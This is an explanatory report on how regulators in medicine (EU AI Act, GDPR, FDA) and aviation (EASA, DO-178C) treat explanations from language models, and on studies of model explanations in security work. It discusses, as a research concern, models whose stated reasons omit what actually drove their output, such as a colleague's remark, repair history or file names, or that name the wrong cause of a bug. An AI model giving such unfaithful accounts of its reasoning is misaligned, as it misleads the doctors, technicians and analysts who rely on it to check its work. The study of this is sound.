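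Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR right is unavailable. A patient probably has neither right in the common situation where a doctor makes her own decision with help from a device that is high-risk only under Annex I. The patient can still ask the doctor to explain the treatment, but she may have only the model's own explanation of its advice.

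The GDPR right may also change. Amendments to the GDPR were still being negotiated when the changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### The FDA's four criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A law of 2016 excludes certain clinical decision support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

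1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation.

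The FDA uses these criteria to decide whether to regulate software as a device. They do not determine whether a hospital may use it. Developers can avoid device regulation by meeting the criteria, so they have a strong reason to make recommendations reviewable. Software that makes recommendations to patients fails the third criterion and is a device, although the FDA does not enforce its requirements for every such product.

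To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends supplying four kinds of information:

- the software's intended use, users and patients;
- the medical information it needs, including how to obtain it and how good it must be;
- a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, with the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- relevant details about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the input.

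According to the guidance, it also helps a professional to understand "how the logic was applied for the patient", for example by matching the patient's details to criteria in a guideline. Developers can use other approaches that also enable an independent review.

In one of the agency's examples, software that lists treatments for kidney failure meets the criterion if it identifies the guideline it implements, describes how the patient fits the guideline's criteria and reports missing information. In another, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not meet the criterion, although its developer had trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The developer had not adequately disclosed which information the software used or whether its test data were independent, and clinicians could not see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

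This last phrase is the clearest sign that the FDA may expect a faithful explanation, because a list of variables that merely could have supported the recommendation would not satisfy it. But the FDA based its conclusion on all three faults together, so the example does not show whether the missing variables alone would have made the software a device.

At a public meeting in March, an FDA official said in answer to a question that software using language models may meet the fourth criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" an independent review (transcript, FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). He referred developers to the general recommendations and did not say how a model's own explanation would count.

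Developers may have to test whether professionals can use the information. The official said the agency has no specific recommendations on what evidence such a test should provide. A weak test could show that doctors find an explanation clear without showing that it helps them notice a wrong recommendation. The trials with radiologists and medical students give good reason to measure both separately.

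### When there is no time to review

The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore counts as a device, however well it explains its alerts.

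In the previous version of the guidance, the agency considered urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that moving it to the fourth leaves the agency's overall approach unchanged. The law firm also criticises the guidance for not making clear which decisions are time-critical. In one of the agency's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion. But at the March meeting, the official said that software warning of harm within 24 hours does not always fail.

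The EU rules have no comparable exclusion for urgent decisions. The FDA's approach fits emergency medicine better because it accounts for cases where an explanation cannot serve as a safeguard because nobody has time to read it.

### A language model suggests an antibiotic

One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. Recommending a single drug would normally fail the third criterion, but the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would fail the first criterion and remain a device.

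Suppose that this software is a language model and the patient is a woman with a bladder infection. Her record shows normal kidney function, a course of the antibiotic trimethoprim last month, and a colleague's remark that nitrofurantoin, another antibiotic, "worked well last time". The model suggests nitrofurantoin. It explains that the guideline recommends this drug, that her kidneys can cope with it, and that the bacteria may now be resistant to trimethoprim. The explanation is medically sound but does not mention the colleague's remark.

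| What the rule requires or recommends | Where it comes from | What could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | FDA guidance, Article 13 | Documentation |
| Test results and known limits | FDA guidance, Article 13 | Documentation |
| The information used, and anything missing from this record | FDA guidance | Documentation and an automatic check of the record |
| Staff who can override the system and know about automation bias | Article 14 | Software design, instructions and training |
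| How this patient's details support the drug | FDA guidance | A cited guideline, matched to her record |
| The key variables that influenced this recommendation | FDA's mammogram example | A faithful explanation |
| The principles actually applied to her data | GDPR, if the decision counts as automated | A faithful explanation or, in part, a tested counterfactual |

Article 86 is not in the table because Annex III does not list prescribing an antibiotic. In the EU the software would probably be a medical device, so Articles 13 and 14 would apply from August 2028.

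Documentation can meet the first three requirements without anyone knowing why the model chose nitrofurantoin. The guideline is more useful to the doctor, if it exists, is up to date and recommends the drug for patients like this one. She can compare its criteria with the record and reach her own conclusion. If they match, the prescription is justified whether or not the colleague's remark influenced the model.

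The guideline is less helpful when it allows several drugs, because it can show that nitrofurantoin is acceptable but not why the model preferred it to the alternatives. If the model follows colleagues' remarks whenever it finds them, it may repeat one doctor's habits throughout a hospital while citing the guideline each time. A doctor reviewing a single case would be unlikely to notice.

What the software must explain therefore depends on the meaning of "basis" in the fourth criterion. If it means the evidence that justifies a recommendation, a well-matched guideline may be enough. This reading is close to Herrewijnen and colleagues' proposal that clinicians should evaluate a self-explanation as an argument. But "basis" could also mean whatever led the software to make the recommendation, in which case the explanation should include the colleague's remark. The kidney example fits either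 meaning because that software applies the guideline directly, so the justification is also the cause, but with a language model the two can differ.

The wording of the law gives some support to the first meaning. The law aims to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software, and a doctor who checks the guideline herself meets that aim. The phrase about key variables that "influenced" the recommendation supports the second meaning. Until the FDA clarifies which meaning applies, a developer cannot be sure that a model that cites guidelines will meet the fourth criterion.

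### The assurance gap

The requirements in the last two rows of the table depend on someone being able to find out what influenced a single recommendation. The developer of the antibiotic software can supply the model's self-explanation, but cannot show that it is faithful in this case. The developer can also supply average results from hint tests or simulatability tests, but these describe how the model behaves across many cases and do not show what happened in this one. The assurance gap is the difference between the evidence an explanation requirement depends on and the evidence a developer can produce for a language model.

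A developer can narrow the gap by testing how each entry in the patient's record affects the model's recommendation. Suppose the record has ten entries. The software runs the model 20 times on the full record and 20 times with each entry removed in turn, a total of 220 runs. If the model suggests nitrofurantoin in 19 of 20 runs with the colleague's remark and in 6 of 20 without it, the remark clearly influenced the recommendation, and the software can report this to the doctor.

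This evidence is better than the model's own account, but incomplete. Removing one entry at a time can miss influences, as in the DiGeorge case, and testing every pair would take another 900 runs. Influences such as the tone of a note are also hard to list as separate entries.

The gap between a model's explanation and what influenced its output is also a legal problem, because none of the rules specifies how faithful an explanation must be or how to test it. If regulators accept any sound medical argument, a developer can comply with text that hides what influenced the model. If they require a faithful account of each recommendation, few language models could currently meet that standard. In the United States, software that fails the fourth criterion can still reach hospitals as a device, after whatever review the FDA requires. EU law offers no such alternative to the GDPR right, so an organisation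 that makes automated decisions with a language model must still describe the principles behind them, which it may be unable to identify.

Many developers also build on another company's model. The European Union requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply, based on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Such an agreement could give the maker of the antibiotic software test results and perhaps access to the model's internal activity, but not a reliable account of each recommendation if the supplier has no way to produce one.

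The developer can avoid part of the problem by giving the language model a smaller task. The model could extract the symptoms, kidney function and previous antibiotics from the record, and fixed rules taken from the guideline could determine the drug. The rule that applied would be the actual reason for the choice, as in the FDA's kidney example. The model might still misread the record, but the doctor could check each extracted fact against the original.

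## What would a language model have to explain to be approved in aviation?

Conventional aircraft software follows fixed rules, and regulators have built their approval process around such rules. The software doesn't have to produce explanations, because an engineer can find the reason for any output in the code.

### From requirement to code to test

Developers of airborne software in Europe and the United States normally follow DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011. In outline, they have to:

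1. Write down what the software must do, for example "sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up".
2. Break this down into requirements detailed enough for a programmer to implement.
3. Write the code for each detailed requirement.
4. Test the code, and record which test covers which requirement.

The records must let an assessor trace each requirement to its code and tests, and each line of code back to a requirement. If a line has no requirement, the developer must remove or justify it, because it could do something nobody asked for.

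The amount of work depends on how much harm a failure could do:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as much more work for the crew | 62 | Every statement in the code |
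| D | Minor | 26 | The requirements, with no minimum share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

At level A, the landing-gear warning needs at least three tests. It must sound when the aircraft is low with its gear up, and stay silent when the aircraft is low with its gear down or high with its gear up. Comparing the first result with each of the others shows that altitude and gear position each affect the warning. These comparisons are counterfactuals, like the ones researchers run on language models. For the warning, they cover every condition because the code lists them all.

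### Where the trace ends

A language model's program code could pass this process, because engineers could trace each line to a requirement such as "multiply these two tables", which has nothing to do with aircraft. But the model's response to a report of low hydraulic pressure depends on its weights, which no requirement specifies.

Code coverage tests are also uninformative for a language model, because the software runs nearly all of its code to answer one question. A developer could execute every statement with a single prompt and learn almost nothing about how the model will answer the next one.

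*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a learned system is hard to approve because it has no detailed design between its requirements and its behaviour for an assessor to inspect. The paper also attributes the difficulty partly to a lack of determinism, because DO-178C assumes the same input always produces the same output. This second argument is weaker, because developers can make a language model far more repeatable by fixing its weights and always picking the most probable token, and they still could not trace its answer to a requirement.

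### What EASA would accept instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and equipment in the EU, has spent several years developing a substitute. In March 2024, it published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out objectives that are not yet binding. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, which means planned work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the system performs well enough on data it has not seen.

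The evidence therefore covers the data, the training and the results. A developer shows that the training data are correct and representative, tests the trained model on separate data, checks that small disturbances do not disrupt it, and verifies the version that will run in service.

All of this depends on the operational domain, the declared conditions in which the system is meant to work. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's newest draft, the agency calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. An assessor can no longer trace an output to a particular rule, but can establish that the system was working within limits its developer had tested.

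A developer can describe the domain of a runway-detecting camera with measurements such as distance, angle and visibility, but language is harder to describe this way. EASA wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the domain, in both range and distribution. A maintenance assistant could check the aircraft type and the edition of the manual, but a technician's note that reads "press low after start, reset, OK on 2nd try" has no obvious range. A developer who buys a commercial model also cannot show that its training data were representative, because the supplier rarely discloses them.

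EASA also sorts systems by how much authority they have. The table takes the four levels from EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, and the explanation needs from the 2024 concept paper, which did not yet include Level 0.

| Level | Division of work | Explanation needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI processes information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Not covered in 2024 |
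| 1A | AI improves what a person perceives | Nothing beyond existing rules on displays |
| 1B | AI helps a person choose a decision or action | Enough to support the person's decision |
| 2A | AI carries out agreed tasks under full oversight | Enough to cooperate |
| 2B | AI and person share a goal and adjust who does what | Enough to negotiate and argue |
| 3A | AI acts by itself, and a person can step in | Enough to override it when necessary |
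| 3B | AI acts with nobody involved | None, because there is no user |

The need for an explanation during use rises with the AI's authority until Level 3B, where it disappears, though engineers and investigators still need an explanation there. The upper limit of Level 0 may be hard to apply. For example, a language model that sorts incident reports overnight influences a decision if its labels determine which reports an analyst reads, even though it might seem to belong at Level 0.

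In the 2024 paper, EASA also restricts learned components according to how severe a failure would be. It would at first accept no component trained by supervised learning, where each training example has a known answer, at levels A or B. It would accept components trained by unsupervised learning, which has no such answers, only at level D. A learned system could therefore not perform a function whose failure might destroy the aircraft, however good its explanations were.

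### An explanation for the investigator

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. This definition is closer to faithfulness than the FDA's phrase "the basis for a recommendation", because a sound argument for a repair could count as the basis for recommending it without showing how the system produced the recommendation.

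The agency then distinguishes two audiences. One is engineers, certification staff and accident investigators, who need detail about the system's inner workings. The developer must establish what each of these groups needs and document the methods that will provide it. The aims are to strengthen the link between input and output, detect remaining bias and rule out unintended behaviour. The methods EASA lists as illustrations, such as maps of the influential parts of an image, come from computer vision. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are attribution methods and activation studies, which still miss much of the calculation.

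EASA's requirement to record data may be more useful. The records must let an investigator reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an incident, along with the system's interactions with its user. For a language model, that would mean keeping the full prompt, every document the software retrieved, the model version and its settings. An investigator could then rerun the case with one detail removed and see whether the answer changed. This works without the model's own account, as long as the supplier keeps the old version available.

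### An explanation for the person using it

Pilots, controllers and maintenance engineers need shorter explanations. EASA's main objectives for explanations to these users are below, each with an assessment of how well text written by a language model could meet it. The "applicant" is the company seeking approval.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Could a model's own explanation meet it? |
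|---|---|---|
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously | Usually |
| EXP-12 | Make them relevant, so that the reader can judge whether a decision is appropriate | Partly, since a reader can check cited facts but not omitted ones |
| EXP-13 | Fit the detail to the task, the situation, the reader's expertise and their trust in the system | Yes, by adjusting length and vocabulary |
| EXP-15 | Define when the explanation becomes available | Yes, this is a design choice |
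| EXP-16 | Give more detail on request | Yes, but the extra text may only justify the answer |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid | Unclear |

EASA suggests that an explanation include the goal of a decision, the context of the system's training, the circumstances the system considered, any trade-offs and the sources of its data. The explanation might also give the reasoning steps and the weight of each factor. A language model will readily list weighted factors when asked. But in the case of the cheerleader with suspected anorexia, the factor with the largest measured effect never appeared in the explanations.

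When a system should explain its actions depends on what the crew can still do. If a system can lower the landing gear, EASA wants it to tell the pilots first, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, the agency sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and would have the system provide one afterwards. Because of the same time pressure, the FDA treats software for urgent decisions as a medical device. In both fields, evidence that the system is safe has to exist before the emergency.

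EASA's guidance on how detailed an explanation should be is less convincing. It expects users who trust the system to accept a brief explanation, while doubtful users may want more. That is probably how people behave, but a designer who follows this guidance will give the least information to check to the users most likely to accept a wrong answer. EASA has a better reason for brevity, which is that a crew under pressure cannot absorb a long text.

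EXP-17, the one-sentence objective on validity, matters most for language models. EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not this one, and EXP-17 does not define "valid". A model that cites the right page of the manual may pass if the word means technically correct. But if the explanation must describe how the system reached its result, as EASA's definition of explainability implies, the applicant needs evidence that it does so faithfully.

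That evidence might not have to cover every individual answer. The objective applies to "each output relevant to the task(s)". Applicants must identify these outputs at the design stage, so EASA probably means kinds of output, such as a suggested diversion airport. An applicant could then propose a measured rate, for instance from hint tests built on aviation cases, but EASA would still have to decide what rate is good enough.

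### Rules still in draft

EASA began turning these ideas into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it presents as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn by supervised or unsupervised methods, but leaves generative AI for a later extension.

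This leaves out language models, partly because of how EASA classifies them. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from the agency, lists them as hybrid AI, a category for techniques that mix machine learning with explicit logic or knowledge. But a language model on its own is a neural network that learned from data, so most of the proposal's concerns still apply to it.

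EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that systems may not keep learning in service and that updates must go through a controlled and documented process. Under this proposed limit, a maintenance organisation could not use an online language model that its supplier changes without notice.

The third issue of the concept paper, which EASA put out for comment on 3 June 2026, goes further. EASA's announcement (2026) mentions reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, but not language models. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that the draft's opening chapters do cover language models, and that they allow cautious use of off-the-shelf models if their performance is carefully evaluated and the criticality of their use is strictly limited. Testing would thus have to make up for some of what a buyer cannot learn about how a model was trained. The draft is still guidance,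 and comments on it closed in August.

A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation. It had apparently not appeared by September, when *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still "moving toward" such requirements. EASA's conference paper also lists the first proposal but not the second. Until the rules are in place, EASA can apply its concept paper to individual projects, so a company seeking approval for a language model would have to negotiate its own conditions.

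The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The agency plans to work within its existing approval system, start with lower-risk uses, and treat AI that stays fixed after training separately from AI that keeps learning. Unlike EASA, the FAA does not list explanation objectives in its roadmap.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position than EASA. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. Applied literally, this would exclude every current language model from those uses. EASA's approach is more practical for tasks where someone can check the result, but it depends on how good that check is.

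### A maintenance assistant that suggests the wrong part

Maintenance is a likely first use for language models in aviation. At a conference in August 2025, the Lufthansa Group described a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model, which it was investigating with EASA under an Innovation Partnership Contract (EASA, 2025). EASA's report gave no results. The following example is hypothetical.

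An aircraft lands with a warning about the air supply from its left engine. A language model reads the pilot's report, the fault messages and the fleet's repair history. It suggests replacing a pressure valve and explains that two of the fault messages fit a sticking valve. The explanation is accurate, but the same messages would also fit a faulty pressure sensor, and the model chose the valve because technicians had replaced that part most often in the past.

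Since a technician makes the decision, the assistant would probably be at Level 1B. It may separately need to be qualified as a tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for people to rely on its output without checking it. In its conference paper, EASA proposes that a tool may not need qualification if staff fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

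The same assistant can fall on either side of this line, depending on how people use it:

| What the technician does | What remains unverified | What the developer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the approved fault-finding procedure from the beginning and uses the suggestion only as a hint | Nothing that affects the repair | Possibly nothing, as far as qualification is concerned |
| Tests the valve but skips the sensor test, because the explanation points to the valve | Whether the sensor is faulty | That its reasons are dependable enough to replace the test |
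| Accepts the assistant's view that the warning was spurious and releases the aircraft | The whole diagnosis | That it very rarely dismisses a real fault |

In the middle row, people rely on the explanation itself. Good statistics on how often the assistant names the right part would not justify skipping the sensor test, because the technician is relying on a different claim, that the evidence from this aircraft points to the valve. She may also treat the suggestion as new evidence from the fault messages when it mostly repeats the fleet history she already knows.

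Full and independent verification is also hard to achieve. A technician who reads the suggestion first may look for signs that confirm it, as some physicians seemed to do with skin images. If she checks the suggestion against a manual page that the assistant selected, she will not notice that it selected the wrong page. If the assistant lists three possible causes, testing all three will not reveal a fourth that it left out. Testing after the repair helps, but an intermittent fault may not appear during the test.

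As with the antibiotic software, the company could avoid most of these problems by giving the model a smaller task, such as turning the pilot's wording into a standard fault code that opens the approved procedure. EASA has noticed that some applicants are already returning to systems built on explicit knowledge because of high safety standards.

A company that wants the assistant to do more should test its reasons separately from its answers. It could take old cases in which the repair is known to have worked, and run each one with and without the fleet's repair history. This would provide three different results:

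- **Accuracy:** how often the assistant names the part that turned out to be faulty.
- **Expert approval:** how often experienced technicians consider its reasons sound.
- **Faithfulness:** how often its reasons mention the repair history in cases where removing that history changes the suggestion.

Good results on the first two can hide a failure on the third. Suppose the valve is at fault in 70 of 100 such cases and the sensor in the other 30. An assistant that always blames the valve will be right 70% of the time, and technicians may find its reasons sound in all 100 cases because the fault messages fit both parts. The company would discover the problem by looking separately at the 30 sensor cases, where the assistant is always wrong and technicians can't tell from its explanation.

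## How far can security analysts rely on a model's explanations?

A technician who doubts a suggested repair can test the part. A security analyst can also check a model's reasons, by looking up an internet address or reading a few lines of a log, but has much less time for each case. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) puts the workload at tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a negligible fraction are real break-ins.

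Analysts in a security operations centre sort security alerts into false alarms and possible attacks. After a break-in, investigators reconstruct what the attacker did from computer logs. Other specialists judge whether a piece of code is vulnerable. Language models now help with all three tasks and give reasons for their conclusions.

Security staff also read emails, file names and program code that an attacker may have written to mislead them. A patient's record can contain mistakes, but normally nobody wrote it to mislead the doctor.

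Because real attacks are rare, most of the explanations analysts see can be for false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 alerts are real, and a model catches all 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will raise about 510 alarms, of which 500 are false. Analysts will spend most of their time rejecting arguments for attacks that never happened, but their most dangerous mistake is to accept an argument that a real attack was harmless.

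### Good explanations of real attacks

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 sets of logs. The researchers produced some of the logs by staging attacks and harmless activity, and took the others from a public dataset with documented attacks. The models had to sort alerts and find three kinds of attacker activity: moving to another computer, setting up a way to keep access, and stealing data.

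When a model correctly detected an attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared its explanation with a description of what the attacker had really done. A score of 5 meant that the description fully supported the explanation:

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.36 | 3.34 | 4.27 |
| Moving to another computer | 5.00 | 4.00 | 4.40 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
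| Keeping access | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 4.12 | 5.00 |
| Stealing data | 4.52 | 3.67 | 4.00 | 3.96 | 5.00 |

Two researchers also rated 30 of the explanations, and the judge's scores were within one point of theirs 93.3% of the time. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models under test, but it doesn't seem to have favoured its own explanations, since it gave them the lowest score for sorting alerts.

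These scores measure whether an explanation is correct, not whether it is faithful to the model's actual reasons. A model might flag a program because of its odd name and then correctly describe how the program stole a password. That explanation could score 5 without mentioning the name.

The scores also cover only the attacks that each model found. GPT-5 scored a perfect 5.00 for explaining movements between computers, but it found only 2 of the 24 movements in the logs that all five models read in the same format. Its few detections may have been the easiest to explain.

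### Convincing reasons for false alarms

The scores exclude explanations for false alarms, which analysts have to reject. In the alert-sorting task, all five models caught all five attacks in the public dataset, but they also flagged many harmless sections of the logs. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged 8% of these sections, Llama 17%, and the two Gemini models about 80%.

Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of the models had raised. In 18 of them, the models' reasons relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. In one case, a computer ran a scheduled task named "clear_logs", and Gemini 2.5 Pro called this "the most damning evidence". Attackers delete logs to hide their tracks, but administrators also delete old ones to save space.

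The researchers checked the facts in these explanations against the logs and found that the task existed and had the name the model gave. An analyst who verified only that would still not know whether the company's own staff had created the task. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) found that sorting alerts at a university's security centre requires this kind of local knowledge about systems, users and recurring patterns.

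Different models often raised different false alarms. Of the distinct false alarms, 350 came from only one or two models each, so a second model's disagreement could help analysts decide which alarms to doubt, although it would not have helped with the "clear_logs" task. A few of the shared alarms were debatable. For example, some security teams would want to investigate a computer switching off its integrity checks.

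### Does the cited evidence exist, and does it matter?

Software can check some parts of an explanation without an analyst. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-4o's explanations of network traffic from industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power grids. Their software reduced each message to six short items, including its direction, its command code and the time since the previous message.

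GPT-4o first labelled each message "normal" or "critical". In a second step, it received the message with that label, copied out the items that supported the label, and suggested one change that would reverse it. The researchers then tested these explanations in four ways:

| Test | Result | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Look for the cited items in the message | All of them were there, word for word | The model did not invent the evidence |
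| Keep only the cited items | The decision held in 95.64% of cases | The cited items were enough for the decision |
| Remove the cited items | The decision changed in 73.15% of cases | The decision depended on the cited items |
| Make the suggested change | The decision changed in 23.43% of cases | The model correctly identified a change that would reverse its decision |

The first test is the easiest to pass, because the model had only six items to copy from. An item can also be present without having influenced the decision. The second and third tests come much closer to measuring faithfulness.

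The 73% is far higher than the 10–12% that Afolabi and colleagues found when they removed evidence that chatbots had cited on medical questions. But Afolabi and colleagues removed one quotation at a time from a long question, while Kong and colleagues removed all the cited items at once from a very short message. Removing half of a message that short might change the decision regardless of which items were removed. Removing the same number of uncited items would show how much of the effect was specific to the cited ones.

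The result also depends on the type of decision. Removing the cited items changed 95% of "critical" decisions but only 44% of "normal" ones. Judging from the overall figure, about 57% of the decisions tested were "critical". In a real plant, where nearly all traffic is normal, the overall figure would be closer to 44%. When a model misses an attack, analysts most need the explanation for its "normal" decision, and explanations of that kind have weaker support.

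Kong and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up a learned weight for each feature of the message. An engineer can read those weights directly. Logistic regression was more accurate on one of the two datasets, at 99.65% compared with 98.22%. On the other, GPT-4o was more accurate, at 98.42% compared with 96.69%, and it missed about 4% of the critical messages while logistic regression missed 14%. GPT-4o needed only instructions and a few examples, whereas logistic regression needed training on labelled traffic. Using the readable model would therefore not have reduced accuracy on the first dataset, but it would have meant missing more attacks on the second.

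### The right verdict about the wrong bug

A model can also correctly report that code is vulnerable but misidentify the fault. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 114 pieces of code with known vulnerabilities, along with the repaired versions. GPT-5 compared each model's stated cause with the cause experts had verified. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong cause. In a sample of 400 comparisons, GPT-5 agreed with human experts about 95% of the time.

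In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function that could read beyond the end of a piece of memory. The fault was in strncpy, a command that copies text. The model's explanation attributed the fault to a different command, sprintf, and described the use of strncpy as "good practice". A developer who relied on this explanation would probably have rewritten the harmless line and left the vulnerability in place.

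Lu and colleagues also changed 100 small programs without affecting what the programs did, for example by renaming variables and adding code that never runs. The models' average score for finding and correctly explaining vulnerabilities fell from about 53 to 27 out of 100. The drop was smaller, from 62 to 48, when the prompt named the type of vulnerability to look for. A model may therefore explain a fault correctly in one version of a program and incorrectly in another.

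If flawed explanations usually came with wrong verdicts, analysts could at least use them as a warning. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, found that they don't. They had six models fill in a structured record of their reasoning about memory faults, listing each variable, each operation and the order of events. Software then compared the record with the code and looked for contradictions:

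| Flaw in the explanation | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or missing variables or operations | 51% | 48% |
| Faulty description of the program's possible paths | 23% | 22% |
| Missing steps | 31% | 31% |
| Events that could not happen in the stated order | 39% | 39% |
| Verdict that contradicts the model's own findings | 64% | 59% |

An analyst who threw out every report with a flaw would discard right and wrong verdicts at about the same rate. Hu and colleagues point out that their software found a flaw in 98% of the reports where all six models had wrongly flagged the same safe function. But reports with correct verdicts contained similar flaws just as often. Some of the flaws may also come from the models filling in an unfamiliar form rather than from faulty reasoning. The software is more useful to a developer who accepts the verdict but needs to know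 which line to repair.

Asking another language model to review the explanation is not a reliable substitute for checking it with software. A reviewer model that read the models' prose found no error in 86.8% of the cases where the software had found one in the structured record. Some of those errors may not have appeared in the prose, since it could differ from the structured record.

### When the assistant calls an attack harmless

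*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested how explanations and verdicts affect working analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent in the trial. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, attempts to trick them into revealing passwords or opening harmful files.

In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 real emails. One group of 52 worked without the agent, and another of 56 saw the agent's verdict and could open a short explanation. The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono created mistakes by reversing some verdicts. For a malicious email that pretended to come from Microsoft 365, for example, he used the agent's explanation of a genuine Microsoft 365 email and made sure that nothing in it obviously conflicted with the malicious one.

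The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent:

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent explained its verdicts, analysts agreed with it much more often if it called an email harmless, whether it was right or wrong, but not clearly more often if it called one malicious. The lay people who judged photographs of moles reacted to explanations in the same way.

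The explanation alone may not have caused this, because the analysts also saw the verdict, knew roughly how accurate the agent was, and worked through a queue that put the emails it considered malicious first. Each analyst judged only one malicious email that the agent had called harmless, so the 46% is about 26 people.

Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails the agent has cleared, because analysts tend to agree with it anyway. Skipping these emails, together with the agent's help on the rest, let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But analysts who had not seen the agent's verdict caught 83% of the malicious emails it had cleared.

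Suppose the agent clears 1,000 emails and 50 of them are malicious, matching the error rate that Bono gave the analysts. At the rates in the trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts would miss 23 of the 50, compared with about 9 for analysts who did not. But the analysts who did not see the verdicts would also wrongly flag about 330 harmless emails, compared with 133 for those who did. Reviewing every email without the agent would therefore create a lot of extra work, but a security team could have analysts check a random sample of cleared emails without seeing the verdict or the explanation.

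Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As practitioners handed more work to models, their main concern shifted from false alarms to attacks that people would miss by relying on the model too much.

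### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance under that condition, and others in which they increased it.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 students. Participants judged alerts correctly 65% of the time with a confidence display, 71% with two or three sentences of reasons, 78% with a counterfactual, and 82% with a confidence display that they could expand to read reasons. In one counterfactual, the alert would have had a lower priority if the address had not been on a list of known threats. The written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

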